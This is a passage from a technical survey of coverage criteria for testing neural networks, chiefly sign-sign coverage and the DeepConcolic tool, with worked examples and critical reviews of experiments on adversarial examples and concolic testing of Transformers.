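Complete SS coverage of the nine pairs takes more tests. These eight are enough: (0, −1), (2, 1), (−1, 1), (2.1, −1), (2.5, −1), (0.5, 1), (−2, −1) and (−16, −1). For example, (0, −1) and (−16, −1) cover the pairs of $n_{2,3}$ with $n_{3,1}$ and $n_{3,2}$. Safety coverage would take 13 tests.

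### Sets of neurons as features

The definitions also apply to features, which in these papers are sets of neurons within one layer. A feature changes sign if all its neurons do, keeps its sign if none of them does, and otherwise does neither. SS coverage of a pair of features requires every neuron in both features to change sign and every other neuron in the condition feature's layer to keep its sign.

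Features are useful because a network may spread one attribute over several neurons. But the definition allows any non-empty set of neurons in a layer to be a feature, so a layer of three neurons has seven features. Two such layers have 49 pairs of features, compared with nine pairs of neurons. A layer of 67 neurons has about 10²⁰ features. A tester has to select a few of them, and the coverage rate depends on the selection.

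In the 2019 journal version, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of four criteria is empirical and that there are other ways to identify causal changes. Guo and colleagues class these four criteria as path-wise because they follow neuron behaviour across layers.

### Why full SS coverage implies full neuron coverage

If a test suite covers every pair of neurons under SS coverage, every decision neuron is on for at least one test, as neuron coverage requires if zero counts as on. This is because each decision neuron belongs to at least one pair, and two tests in the suite cover that pair. By definition, the neuron has different signs on those two tests, so it is on for one of them.

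Sun and colleagues state this result for all hidden neurons. Their proof treats neurons in the first hidden layer as decisions whose conditions are the network's inputs, but inputs have no ReLU, so the paper's definition of sign does not apply to them. The proof is easy to repair, because these neurons are also conditions for the second hidden layer. SS coverage requires condition neurons to change sign too, so each of them is on for at least one test.

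The converse is false, as the 100% neuron coverage and 0% SS coverage of (0, 1) and (0, −1) show.

### Whether the effect is independent

Sun and colleagues claim in their concolic testing paper that SS coverage isolates the effect of one neuron, as MC/DC does for one condition, because the other neurons in the layer must keep their signs "to ensure that the change is independent". This reasoning works for a program, where a condition is either true or false, so a condition that stays true has not changed. But a neuron that stays on can still change its output from 2 to 200, so keeping the other neurons' signs fixed does not guarantee that the effect comes from one neuron alone.

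The paper's own example of SS coverage shows the difference. Between (0.1, 0) and (0, −1), the outputs of layer 2 change from (0.4, 0, 0) to (0, 2, 0). The formula for $u_{3,1}$ gives the effect of each change separately:

| Outputs of layer 2 | Change from the first input | $u_{3,1}$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0, 0) | none | 0.8 |
| (0, 0, 0) | only $n_{2,1}$ turns off | 0 |
| (0.4, 2, 0) | only $n_{2,2}$ rises | −13.2 |
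| (0, 2, 0) | both, as in the second input | −14 |

Turning off $n_{2,1}$ alone leaves $n_{3,1}$ at zero, which counts as on. Raising $n_{2,2}$ alone turns $n_{3,1}$ off. Therefore $n_{2,2}$, whose sign did not change, caused the flip, but SS coverage attributes the flip to $n_{2,1}$.

This counterexample depends on counting zero as on. Otherwise, $n_{2,2}$ would also change sign between the two inputs, and the inputs would not cover the pair. But the paper's example of SV coverage has the same problem without any zeros. The value of $n_{3,2}$ is $3v_{2,1} + 6v_{2,2} - 5v_{2,3}$, and it falls from 12 to 2.1 between (0, −1) and (0.1, −0.1). Turning on $n_{2,1}$ alone would raise it to 12.9, so the fall comes entirely from $n_{2,2}$, whose output drops from 2 to 0.2.

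In other networks, SS coverage can also go wrong without zeros. Suppose a decision neuron's value is a + b − c, where a, b and c are the outputs of three condition neurons. These outputs are (1, 5, 1) in one test and (0, 1, 5) in another, where the first neuron is clearly off. Only that condition neuron changes sign, and the decision neuron's value falls from 5 to −4, so the tests cover the pair. Yet turning off the first neuron alone would lower the value only to 4, and the decision neuron would stay on.

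An independent test would have to hold the outputs of the other condition neurons fixed, not only their signs. In the example network, the inputs (0, −1) and (2.5, −1) do this. Both give an output of 2 at $n_{2,2}$ and 0 at $n_{2,3}$. Only $n_{2,1}$ changes, from 0 to 9, so it alone accounts for the rise in $n_{3,1}$ from −14 to 4.

In larger networks, such inputs may be hard to find or may not exist. Every neuron that stays on adds an equation that the second input must satisfy, and a layer may have dozens of such neurons. A requirement that only the signs stay fixed is easier to satisfy, but it supports a weaker conclusion. Complete SS coverage shows that each condition neuron and each decision neuron have changed sign together while the rest of the condition layer kept its signs, but not that one change caused the other.

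Sekhon and Fleming proposed a related criterion that also covers combinations of neurons within the condition layer, because interactions between these neurons may cause failures. Ten random inputs achieved 8.9% coverage, and 550 inputs generated to increase coverage achieved 31%.

### The number of pairs

The smallest of the ten digit classifiers that Sun and colleagues tested has hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, which gives 67 × 22 + 22 × 63 = 2,860 pairs of neurons in adjacent hidden layers. The largest, with hidden layers of 76, 55, 74, 98 and 75 neurons, has 22,852 pairs. Doubling the width of every layer quadruples the number of pairs. VGG16, a photograph classifier, has two adjacent layers of 4,096 neurons each, which alone form almost 16.8 million pairs.

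To find a second input for a given pair, Sun and colleagues used linear programming (LP), which finds the best values of variables under linear constraints. On the largest digit classifier, one LP call took 0.49 seconds on average for the first two hidden layers, with 862 variables and 3,290 constraints. For the last hidden layer and the output layer, it took 0.94 seconds, with 1,164 variables and 3,894 constraints. At these speeds, one call for each of the 22,852 pairs would take about four and a half hours. The 16.8 million pairs in VGG16 would take more than six months even at one second per call, and calls for such a large network would be slower.

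As a shortcut, Sun and colleagues kept only the ten condition neurons with the largest absolute weights for each decision neuron, since these are likely to influence it most. This reduced the number of pairs from 22,852 to 3,020. Across the ten networks, coverage rates and shares of adversarial examples stayed within a few percentage points of the results for all pairs.

Measuring the SS coverage of an existing suite also takes a lot of computation, because it involves comparing tests in pairs. The 10,000 test images of MNIST form almost 50 million pairs. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, calculate that the computation grows with the square of the number of tests and the square of the number of neurons. They therefore left SS coverage out of their experiments on language models.

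### Searching with gradients

For networks too large for LP, Sun and colleagues wrote a search that uses gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input affect the network's output. The search looks for two inputs that cover a given pair of neurons or features:

1. It takes an image $x_1$ from the dataset and creates a second image $x_2$ with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). This is a standard way of making adversarial examples, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that most increases the network's error.
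2. It checks whether the two images cover the pair. If they do, the search returns them.
3. If neurons outside the pair have broken the requirements, for example because other condition neurons have changed sign, $x_2$ is too different from $x_1$. The search then moves it closer.
4. If the neurons outside the pair meet the requirements but the pair itself does not, the search moves $x_2$ further away.
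5. It adjusts the step size by binary search and repeats the check up to a fixed number of times, then tries another starting image.

The search only follows the direction of the gradient, so it can miss suitable inputs. An uncovered pair therefore does not prove that no such inputs exist.

### Experiments on digits and photographs

Sun and colleagues trained ten fully connected networks of random sizes on MNIST, each with an accuracy of at least 97%. They generated tests with LP, choosing the second input of each pair to be as close as possible to the first by $L_\infty$ distance. They then counted the share of test pairs that were adversarial examples:

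| Criterion | Coverage rate across ten networks | Share of adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| SS | 86.7% to 100% | 5.8% to 18.9% |
| VS | 99.1% to 100% | 5.0% to 15.8% |
| SV | 98.3% to 100% | 2.4% to 6.7% |
| VV | 93.9% to 100% | 4.5% to 21.1% |

The three networks with SS coverage below 90% all have five hidden layers. In the three networks that Sun and colleagues examined layer by layer, pairs tended to be harder to cover in deeper layers, and most of the adversarial examples came from tests of the middle layers.

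The reported rates of VS and VV coverage are easier to achieve than they look. To save time, the researchers left the value function for the condition neuron unspecified. Without that function, both criteria are the same for every condition neuron in a layer. Two tests that cover a decision neuron's pair with one condition neuron therefore also cover its pairs with all the others in that layer. For the layers of 98 and 75 neurons in the largest network, 75 suitable pairs of tests could cover all 7,350 pairs of neurons.

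The gradient search handled the larger networks. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, it achieved SS coverage above 90%. The journal version also reports that, on average, 84.36% of the generated tests were adversarial. Tests of deeper layers found adversarial examples with smaller changes to the image.

On VGG16, Sun and colleagues sampled 2,000 pairs of features. In each pair, the decision was a single neuron and the condition was an arbitrary set of neurons, up to a maximum share of its layer. With maximum shares of 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, the proportions of adversarial examples were 10.5%, 13.6% and 14.6%. Smaller sets led to adversarial examples with smaller changes. In one adversarial example, VGG16 labelled a traffic light as a lipstick. The experiment shows that the search can run on a large network but, because the sets were arbitrary, not that it exercised attributes the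 network had learned.

They also tried a version of SV coverage in which the decision neuron had to exceed its highest training value, with condition sets of up to 10% of a layer. The proportion of adversarial examples rose to 22.7%, but the changes to the images were much larger than with SS coverage, so it is less certain that a person would give the original and changed images the same label.

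### The missing control

These results show that tests generated for the criteria include adversarial examples, but not that the criteria helped to find them. Both methods look for a second image that differs slightly from the first, and such images are often adversarial regardless of neuron activations. The gradient search even begins with an adversarial attack, so the 84.36% on CIFAR-10 could come mostly from that attack.

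Neither version of the paper reports a control that runs the same search from the same images, with the same number of steps and similar distances, but without any requirement on pairs of neurons. If such a control found as many adversarial examples, the criterion would have added nothing to the count. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study in which Li and colleagues suggested that searching for adversarial examples may contribute more to finding errors than structural coverage does.

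The journal version contains the closest thing to a control. Sun and colleagues compared two convolutional digit classifiers, one with 14,208 hidden neurons and one with 1,536. SS coverage was at least 99.7% for both in the parts they tested, but about 1.6% of tests were adversarial for the larger network and about 7% for the smaller one. They then attacked both networks with FGSM alone, and the smaller network was again more vulnerable. They present this as confirmation of their result, but it also means that FGSM was enough to rank the two networks without a coverage criterion.

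### SS coverage of existing test sets

Sun and colleagues emphasise that a coverage criterion is ultimately meant to measure how much of a network's function the tests exercise, and that counting adversarial examples does not measure this. In another experiment, they used the ten digits to represent the functions of a digit classifier. They measured coverage on all the test images of the digit 0, then added the images of 1, and so on. Neuron coverage was above 90% with zeros alone. SS coverage rose roughly linearly as they added digits, and stayed below about 30% on most or all of the networks.

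However, the number of images also rose. Ten digits have about ten times as many images as one digit, and about a hundred times as many pairs of images that could cover a pair of neurons. The experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of size.

Usman and colleagues did separate them, by using 800 images in every suite regardless of the number of digits. SS coverage was 0% from one digit to ten, and also with and without images containing a hidden trigger. It rose slightly above zero when they included adversarial examples. Their tool treats each feature map, a set of neurons that apply the same filter across an image, as a single unit. Sign changes are harder to achieve for a whole feature map than for a single neuron, so these results do not directly contradict those of Sun and colleagues.

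On complete standard test sets, Usman and colleagues measured SS coverage ranging from 5.8% for LeNet-1 to 44.2% for LeNet-4. Ordinary images are poorly suited to the criterion because they usually differ in too many neurons at once. SS coverage allows only one change in the condition layer, but in Pei and colleagues' experiment on LeNet-5, even two images of the same digit differed in about 20 neurons on average. A low rate on a standard test set may therefore reflect how far apart the images are more than how well they test the network.

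Chen and colleagues left SS coverage out of their main study because of the computation it requires, but they ran a small experiment on a VGG-16 network for CIFAR-10 to test whether suites with more adversarial examples have higher SS coverage. They built 200 test suites with different mixtures of ordinary and adversarial images, each containing 1,000 images so that suite size could not affect the comparison. The rank correlation between SS coverage and the share of adversarial images was −0.54, which means that suites with more adversarial images tended to have lower SS coverage. A tester would want the opposite from a measure of fault-finding ability. The experiment covers only one network and one method of attack.

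## How DeepConcolic generates tests

Standard test images leave most pairs of neurons uncovered under SS coverage, so a tester who wants higher coverage must create new inputs. DeepConcolic generates them for any criterion that the tester can write as a list of suitable formulas. Sun and colleagues presented it in September 2018 at a software engineering conference in Montpellier. The method starts from one input or a small set and adds tests one at a time, aiming each at a test condition that the suite does not yet satisfy.

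### Test conditions as formulas

The formulas belong to a logic called quantified linear arithmetic over rationals. Each formula begins with "there exists" (∃) or "for all" (∀), applied to one or two inputs, then places constraints on neuron values before or after ReLU. A constraint can add and subtract these values, multiply them by constants and compare the result with zero, but it cannot multiply two neuron values. The tester can join constraints with "and", negate them, or require that a certain number of them hold.

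Neuron coverage needs one formula for each hidden neuron:

$$\exists x.\; u[x]_{k,i} = v[x]_{k,i}$$

The values u and v are equal exactly when the neuron is on. In the running example, the input (0, 1) satisfies the formula for $n_{3,1}$, where both values are 3, but not the formula for $n_{3,2}$, where u is −2 and v is 0.

SS coverage needs a formula with two inputs for each pair of neurons. If $p_{k,i}$ records whether neuron $n_{k,i}$ is on for the first input, and $q_{k,i}$ whether it is on for the second, the formula is

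$$\exists x_1, x_2.\; p_{k,i} \neq q_{k,i} \;\wedge\; p_{k+1,j} \neq q_{k+1,j} \;\wedge\; p_{k,l} = q_{k,l} \text{ for every } l \neq i$$

Boundary coverage has two formulas for each neuron, one for each end of its range:

$$\exists x.\; u[x]_{k,i} - h_{k,i} > 0, \qquad \exists x.\; u[x]_{k,i} - l_{k,i} < 0$$

Unlike *DeepGauge*, Sun and colleagues compare the bounds with the value before ReLU. That value, unlike a ReLU output, can be negative, so a test can push it below a lower bound of zero.

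The counting constraint lets the notation express other criteria, such as top-k coverage. A neuron is among the k most active in its layer if fewer than k neurons there have a larger value.

Checking whether a given suite satisfies a formula is fast, but deciding whether any suite could satisfy it is NP-complete, so no known method does this efficiently in every case. DeepConcolic therefore searches for suitable inputs and drops a condition when the search takes too much computation.

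### Choosing a condition and a starting test

The algorithm takes a network, a starting input and a list of test conditions, and repeats these steps:

1. It removes from the list every condition that the suite already satisfies.
2. It runs the existing tests and finds the unmet condition that one of them comes closest to satisfying. It picks this condition and this test.
3. It solves for a new input, as close as possible to the chosen test, that satisfies the condition.
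4. It adds the new input to the suite if the input is valid. If not, it returns to step 2, and when it reaches a limit on computation it records the condition as failed.

The loop ends when only failed conditions remain. Step 2 is the concrete half of concolic testing and step 3 the symbolic half.

"Closest" means something different for each criterion. For neuron coverage, the algorithm picks the test t and the uncovered neuron i in layer k with the highest value of $c_k \cdot u[t]_{k,i}$. The constant $c_k$ compensates for differences in scale between layers, and the tester estimates it from a large sample of inputs.

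With (0, 1) as the only test in the running example, two neurons are off, $n_{2,2}$ and $n_{3,2}$, both with a value of −2. The average size of the values is 4/3 in layer 2 and 13/3 in layer 3. Dividing by these averages gives −1.5 for $n_{2,2}$ and −0.46 for $n_{3,2}$, so the algorithm picks $n_{3,2}$.

### Solving within one activation pattern

Because the network is linear within one activation pattern, the solver can replace every ReLU with the case that applies once a concrete run has shown which neurons are on. If $ap[t]$ is the activation pattern of the chosen test t, the constraints are

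$$\mathbf{u}_{k,i} = b_{k,i} + \sum_j w_{k-1,j,i} \cdot \mathbf{v}_{k-1,j}$$

$$\mathbf{u}_{k,i} \geq 0 \;\wedge\; \mathbf{v}_{k,i} = \mathbf{u}_{k,i} \quad \text{if } ap[t]_{k,i} \text{ is on}$$

$$\mathbf{u}_{k,i} < 0 \;\wedge\; \mathbf{v}_{k,i} = 0 \quad \text{if } ap[t]_{k,i} \text{ is off}$$

The variables in bold are unknowns. Together the constraints describe every input with the same pattern as t, and they form an LP.

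To turn on a neuron in layer k, DeepConcolic reverses the sign of that neuron and keeps the signs of all neurons in earlier layers. It drops the sign constraints on the rest of layer k and on later layers, which can't affect the target. It also uses the solver to find the valid solution nearest to t. For the $L_\infty$ distance, this objective is linear too, because the solver can minimise a number d while keeping every input value within d of its original. Straight-line distance involves squares, so an LP cannot use it.

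For the seed (0, 1) and the target $n_{3,2}$, the program is to minimise d subject to

$$4x_1 + x_2 \geq 0, \qquad -2x_2 < 0, \qquad -x_1 + x_2 \geq 0$$

$$17x_1 - 2x_2 \geq 0$$

$$|x_1| \leq d, \qquad |x_2 - 1| \leq d$$

The first line keeps the signs of layer 2 unchanged, and the second activates $n_{3,2}$. The value of $n_{3,2}$ rises when $x_1$ rises and when $x_2$ falls, so the smallest change raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$ by the same amount d. The value is then 17d − 2(1 − d) = 19d − 2, which reaches zero at d = 2/19. The new input is (2/19, 17/19), or about (0.105, 0.895).

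Running the network on this input confirms the solution. Layer 2 has u values of about (1.32, −1.79, 0.79), with the same signs as before, and layer 3 has about (3.42, 0, 5.79). Neuron coverage rises from four of the six neurons to five.

However, the value of $n_{3,2}$ is now exactly zero. Sun and colleagues count this as on, but the neuron's output is the same as when it was off, so it contributes nothing to the next layer. This happens because the objective favors the nearest input that turns the neuron on, which usually lies on the boundary where the neuron's value is zero. *DeepXplore* uses a strict inequality, under which the new test would not cover the neuron. A tester who wants the neuron to have an effect would have to require a positive minimum value.

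The remaining neuron, $n_{2,2}$, has the value $-2x_2$, so it turns on only when $x_2$ is zero or less. DeepConcolic may use such an input only if it passes the validity check. Sun and colleagues call an input valid if it lies within a distance $b$ of some input whose correct label is known. Their experiments set $b$ to 0.3 for the $L_\infty$ distance. If (0, 1) is the only labelled input, every input that activates $n_{2,2}$ is at least 1 away from it, so they all fail the check. The loop then records the condition as failed and stops at 83% coverage. With $b$ set to 1, it could reach 100%. The highest attainable coverage thus depends on $b$ and the labelled data as well as on the network.

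The other criteria change only a few constraints. For boundary coverage, the LP keeps the whole activation pattern and requires the neuron's value to exceed its upper bound or fall below its lower bound. Within this pattern, the value of $n_{3,3}$ is $-13x_1 + 8x_2$, so if its upper bound were 10, the seed (0, 1) would need to move by just over 2/21.

For SS coverage, the LP reverses the signs of both neurons in the pair and keeps the signs of the other condition neurons. (The requirement to keep the other signs appears in the text but is missing from the printed formula for the new pattern.) For a given decision neuron, the algorithm picks the condition neuron whose value is closest to zero, because it should be the easiest to flip. It ignores how that neuron affects the decision.

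In the running example, this rule can fail to produce a usable test. For the decision neuron $n_{3,2}$ and the seed (0, 1), the condition neurons $n_{2,1}$ and $n_{2,3}$ tie with values of 1. Turning off $n_{2,1}$ removes the only positive contribution to $n_{3,2}$, so $n_{3,2}$ stays off and the LP has no solution. Turning off $n_{2,3}$ works, but the nearest suitable inputs lie just past (0.5, 0.5). They are almost five times as far from the seed as the input for neuron coverage, and beyond the distance limit of 0.3.

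### What an infeasible program means

The LP method is guaranteed to return a suitable pair of inputs only if one exists among inputs with the activation pattern that the LP has fixed. Sun and colleagues state the guarantee without this restriction in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*.

Suppose the seed is (0, −1) and the target is $n_{3,1}$, whose value is −14. In layer 2, only $n_{2,2}$ is on. Under these signs, the value of $n_{3,1}$ is $14x_2$, and $n_{2,2}$ stays on only if $x_2$ is zero or less, so the target could turn on only at $x_2 = 0$. The other two neurons must stay off, but at $x_2 = 0$, $n_{2,1}$ is off only if $x_1$ is negative and $n_{2,3}$ is off only if $x_1$ is positive. The LP is therefore infeasible, even though the input (0, 1) activates $n_{3,1}$ with a value of 3.

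An infeasible LP therefore doesn't show that a condition is unreachable. DeepConcolic may satisfy the condition later from another test with a different pattern, so its success depends on which tests are already in the suite. Proving that no input can activate a neuron in the second hidden layer could require an LP for every combination of signs in the first. The running example has at most eight combinations. The smallest of the ten digit classifiers from the MC/DC experiments has 67 neurons in its first hidden layer, so it has up to 2⁶⁷, or about 1.5 × 10²⁰, combinations.

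The coverage rate counts conditions that no input can satisfy as uncovered, along with those that the search failed to satisfy. A result of 85% may mean that the suite is incomplete or that the other 15% of conditions are impossible to satisfy, and the tool cannot distinguish these cases.

### Changing as few pixels as possible

An LP for the $L_\infty$ distance tends to change many pixels slightly. For testers who prefer to change a few pixels by any amount, DeepConcolic can minimise the $L_0$ distance instead. This distance is not linear, so the tool uses a global optimisation method that Ruan, Wu and others had developed for measuring robustness, with the test condition as the objective.

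The $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ distances favour different tests. In the running example, the LP solution (2/19, 17/19) changes both inputs. Changing only $x_1$, to 2/17, also turns on $n_{3,2}$. This solution is better by $L_0$ because it changes one input instead of two, but worse by $L_\infty$ because its largest change is 0.118 instead of 0.105.

Sun and colleagues count this optimisation as symbolic analysis because, like a constraint solver, it works with a set of test cases in a single run. This is a broad use of "symbolic", because the optimiser can miss a suitable input even within a region where the LP analyses all inputs exactly.

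### Testing how sharply the output can change

DeepConcolic also has a criterion that doesn't refer to hidden neurons. A network is Lipschitz continuous with constant c if its output never changes by more than c times the change in its input:

$$\|v[x_1]_K - v[x_2]_K\| \leq c \cdot \|x_1 - x_2\|$$

where K is the output layer. The paper prints the subscript 1, which elsewhere refers to the input layer. Read literally, both sides would measure the same change in the input, and every constant of at least 1 would hold for every network.

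The test condition for each small region of the input space requires two inputs that violate the inequality for a given c. Satisfying it reveals a weakness in the network, because it shows that the output can change more sharply than c allows. Full coverage is often impossible because c may be a valid constant for some regions.

If layer 3 of the running example is treated as the output, the effect of an input change depends heavily on its direction. Moving from (0, 1) to (0.1, 1.1) changes the outputs from (3, 0, 8) to (4, 0, 7.5). The largest output change is 1, which is 10 times the 0.1 change in each input. Moving from (0, 1) to (−0.1, 1.1) gives (2.6, 0, 10.1), where the largest change is 2.1 and the ratio is 21. Random sampling would soon find the steeper direction with two inputs, but an MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a random change is unlikely to move most of them in the direction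 that changes the output more.

To find steep directions, Sun and colleagues use compass search. This method tries a step up and a step down in each input value, moves wherever the objective improves, and shortens the step when nothing helps. It needs no gradients. The search has three stages:

1. Starting from the centre $t_0$ of a region, it looks for an input $t_1$ in the region whose output is as far as possible from that of $t_0$. It stops if the pair violates the inequality.
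2. If it finds no violation, it keeps the best $t_1$ and looks for a second input $t_2$ whose output is as far as possible from that of $t_1$. It can then repeat this with $t_2$ in place of $t_1$.
3. When it makes no further progress, it reports failure and returns the largest ratio it has found.

The experiments tested constants from 0.01 to 20 in regions around 50 MNIST images and 50 CIFAR-10 images. The baseline was up to a million random pairs of inputs per region. For the first MNIST image, the highest ratio from random pairs was 3.23 and most were below 2, while compass search reached 10.38. Compass search also did better than random sampling across the other images from both datasets.

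A ratio of 10.38 means that the true constant for that region is at least 10.38, but it may be much larger. The comparison is also weak evidence for concolic testing in particular, because almost any optimiser should beat random guessing at finding an extreme value. A gradient-based search for the same ratio would have been a more informative baseline.

### Checking labels

After generating a suite, DeepConcolic looks for adversarial examples with its distance-based oracle, which compares each test with the nearest labelled input.

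The earlier tools that Sun and colleagues compare with DeepConcolic use the oracle to guide their search. DeepConcolic generates tests only for coverage and checks labels afterwards, so a tester could replace the oracle without changing the generator. But the LP does not direct the search towards a wrong label, and its objective keeps each new input close to an old one, where the label is least likely to change.

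The oracle also depends on the distance limit. The experiments allow every pixel to change by up to 0.3 under $L_\infty$, or 100 pixels to change completely under $L_0$, which is more than an eighth of an MNIST image. Some of the adversarial examples under $L_\infty$ gradually reverse black and white. A person might still read the digit, but the study did not include human labeling of the images.

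### Coverage and adversarial examples in the 2018 experiments

Sun and colleagues first compared DeepConcolic with DeepXplore on neuron coverage, starting both tools from one random image. DeepXplore changes images by altering the lighting, covering an area, or blacking out small spots. Because DeepXplore compares several networks, the researchers added two of its default models to their own.

| Neuron coverage | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
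|---|---|---|
| DeepConcolic, $L_\infty$ | 97.60% | 84.98% |
| DeepConcolic, $L_0$ | 95.91% | 98.63% |
| DeepXplore, lighting | 80.77% | 77.56% |
| DeepXplore, covered area | 82.68% | 81.48% |
| DeepXplore, black spots | 81.61% | 83.25% |

DeepConcolic achieved higher coverage in every case, though its LP method led by less than two percentage points on CIFAR-10. DeepXplore finished in seconds, whereas the experiments had a 12-hour timeout. The comparison therefore doesn't show which tool would cover more in the same time, or what DeepXplore would have covered from a larger set of images. About 25 random inputs can also bring neuron coverage close to 100%, with less computation than either tool. DeepConcolic's ability to start from a single image is more useful for conditions that ordinary images rarely satisfy.

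The second experiment measured the share of tests that were adversarial:

| Criterion | MNIST, $L_\infty$ | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ | MNIST, $L_0$ | CIFAR-10, $L_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| SS coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | – | – |
| Boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

The results for SS coverage under $L_0$ are missing because the global optimisation took too much computation. Some adversarial examples differed from their originals by the smallest possible distance, which is one pixel under $L_0$ and 1/255, the smallest step in a pixel's brightness, under $L_\infty$.

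On MNIST, neuron coverage, the weakest criterion, appears to find by far the most errors, but the difference may come partly from how the runs were set up. The neuron coverage runs began with one image and targeted all the neurons, while the SS and boundary coverage runs began with 1,000 images and targeted only a subset. If the shares of errors include the starting images, the 1,000 ordinary images would lower the shares for SS and boundary coverage. Even if they don't, a run that starts from one image builds many of its tests on earlier generated ones and can move further from the original.

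For SS coverage, the share of tests that are adversarial varies widely with the set-up. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, 5.8% to 18.9% of LP-generated tests for the same criterion, dataset and distance were adversarial, compared with 0.02% here. For neuron coverage, MNIST has a higher share of adversarial tests than CIFAR-10 under $L_\infty$ but a lower share under $L_0$. The table gives no reason to prefer one criterion to another. Sun and colleagues conclude that researchers should examine coverage criteria with several distance measures.

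### The tool from 2019 to 2021

In May 2019, Sun and colleagues described DeepConcolic in a four-page tool paper for the International Conference on Software Engineering in Montreal. Their demonstration was scheduled half an hour before a talk by Zenan Li and colleagues, "Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading", which raised an early objection to the tool's purpose.

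Berthier and colleagues report that by 2021 the tool also had a gradient-based search for SS coverage and a simple fuzzer, which changes inputs at random and ignores coverage. They hoped to alternate the fuzzer with the symbolic search but had not yet built this. Testers could also set a minimum distance for each new input, with some random variation, so that the LP would not always make the smallest possible change.

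Another addition is an optional filter for data other than images, which rejects new inputs that look like outliers. Almost any combination of pixel values is a valid image, but a set of sensor readings can be physically impossible even when each reading is only slightly off. The filter compares how densely the training data surround a new input with how densely they surround its neighbours.

The tutorial also introduces criteria based on features that the tool extracts from the network. The tool uses a technique such as principal component analysis to find a few directions along which the values in a layer vary most, then divides each direction into intervals. Feature coverage is the share of intervals that the test suite reaches, and feature-dependence coverage also considers combinations of intervals in successive layers. A Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on each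 other, records how often the tests reach each interval.

The tutorial's example runs give an idea of the computation involved. They use a classifier for small pictures of clothing, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer:

| Criterion and search method | Attempts | Coverage | Tests added | Adversarial | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron, $L_0$ | 100 | 36.5% to 56.9% | 92 | 4 | under 1 minute |
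| Neuron, first layer only, LP | 10 | 37.5% to 37.8% | 10 | 0 | under 15 minutes |
| SS, LP | 10 | 0% to 0.003% | 3 | 0 | under 15 minutes |
| SS, relaxed, gradients | 10 | 0% to 1.4% | 7 | 0 | about 12 minutes |
| Feature, LP | 10 | 86.7% to 86.7% | 5 | 0 | under 10 minutes |
| Feature, $L_0$ | 10 | 86.7% to 95.6% | 4 | 1 | not given |
| Feature-dependence, LP | 10 | 81.4% to 86.7% | 2 | 0 | under 1 hour |

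The LPs for SS coverage had more than 100,000 constraints each, and solving them in the stated time requires an advanced solver such as CPLEX. At 0.003% per quarter of an hour, complete coverage would take roughly ten months. Coverage starts at 0% despite the 100 starting images because the tool does not check those images against each other. The gradient search's much higher rate is for an easier criterion, because the search lets a tenth of the condition neurons change sign together.

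For feature coverage, the LP method added five tests without reaching a new interval. Berthier and colleagues explain that the encoding is approximate, so a solution can miss its target. The tool keeps such inputs because they tend to be closer to the target than the tests it derived them from. The features capture only part of the network's behaviour, accounting for less than a fifth of the variation in neuron values in the first two of the three layers.

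In a second example, high coverage resulted from a technicality. The network recognises human activities, such as walking or lying down, from 561 smartphone measurements. One random input gave 99.4% neuron coverage because each hidden layer applies ReLU internally, so the tool receives only outputs of zero or more and counts every hidden neuron as on. The three uncovered neurons were in the output layer, and an $L_0$ search activated them with three tests.

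In a separate run with LPs, all 100 attempts were infeasible. Berthier and colleagues infer that no input near the seed activates the target neuron. But an infeasible LP rules out only inputs with the activation pattern it fixes, so a nearby input with a different pattern might still activate the neuron.

### Concolic testing without coverage

Other researchers have kept the symbolic part of the method but dropped coverage as its goal. *Symbolic Execution for Attribution and Attack Synthesis in Neural Networks* (Pasareanu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepCheck, which uses a lightweight symbolic analysis of digit classifiers to identify important pixels and create adversarial examples. Guo and colleagues find in their survey that concolic testing of networks is limited by its focus on neuron activations, a shallow representation of what a network does.

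More recent work builds on PyCT, a concolic testing tool for Python programs. PyCT runs the network as ordinary Python code and reverses its comparisons one at a time, as DART and CUTE did for C programs. It stops when the network's label changes, so it needs no coverage criterion.

*Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extended this method to Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A Transformer scores how much each part of the input should influence each other part, then converts the scores into weights with exponential functions. The solver cannot handle exponentials of unknown values, so PyCT substitutes the numbers from the current run. The comparisons that find the largest score in each row remain symbolic.

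In a small example, one input value v is 2, so the condition 12 > 6v + 6 is false. PyCT negates this condition, the solver returns v = −3, and the label changes from 9 to 8. Because of the substituted numbers, a solution might not behave as predicted, so PyCT reruns the original network before it reports a label change.

The main experiment used 100 CIFAR-10 images on each of five networks: three small Transformers and two convolutional networks. PyCT could change one input value per image and had 15 minutes for each. It changed the label in 300 of the 500 cases, compared with 75 for differential evolution, a search method that sees only the network's outputs. Only PyCT succeeded in 236 cases, and only differential evolution in 11. On one of the Transformers, assigning random values to the input value that PyCT would have changed succeeded in only 1% to 5% of cases, so the choice of input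 value does not explain the result. The experiments on SS coverage lack this kind of control.

Hong and colleagues also tested the order in which PyCT tries the comparisons. They combined SHAP, a method for estimating how much each neuron contributes to the output, with a preference for short paths, which are easier to solve. On the two-layer Transformer, with half an hour per image, this raised successes from 56 to 60 out of 100 and cut the median time from 468 to 230 seconds. But the preference for short paths alone also achieved 60 successes, with a median of 239 seconds, while SHAP alone achieved only 40. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from preferring short paths. The times exclude calculating the SHAP values.

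The networks were small, with fewer than 400,000 parameters in each Transformer. They had already misclassified some of the images, so a changed label is not always a new error. The experiment shows that concolic testing can find label changes efficiently at this scale, but it doesn't test whether coverage is a useful guide.

Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, use PyCT to find discrimination, which they define as two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as race or gender, receiving different labels. Their tool, PyFair, joins two copies of the network that receive the same values for all other attributes. The joint network outputs 1 if the copies disagree, so PyFair searches for an input that produces a 1.

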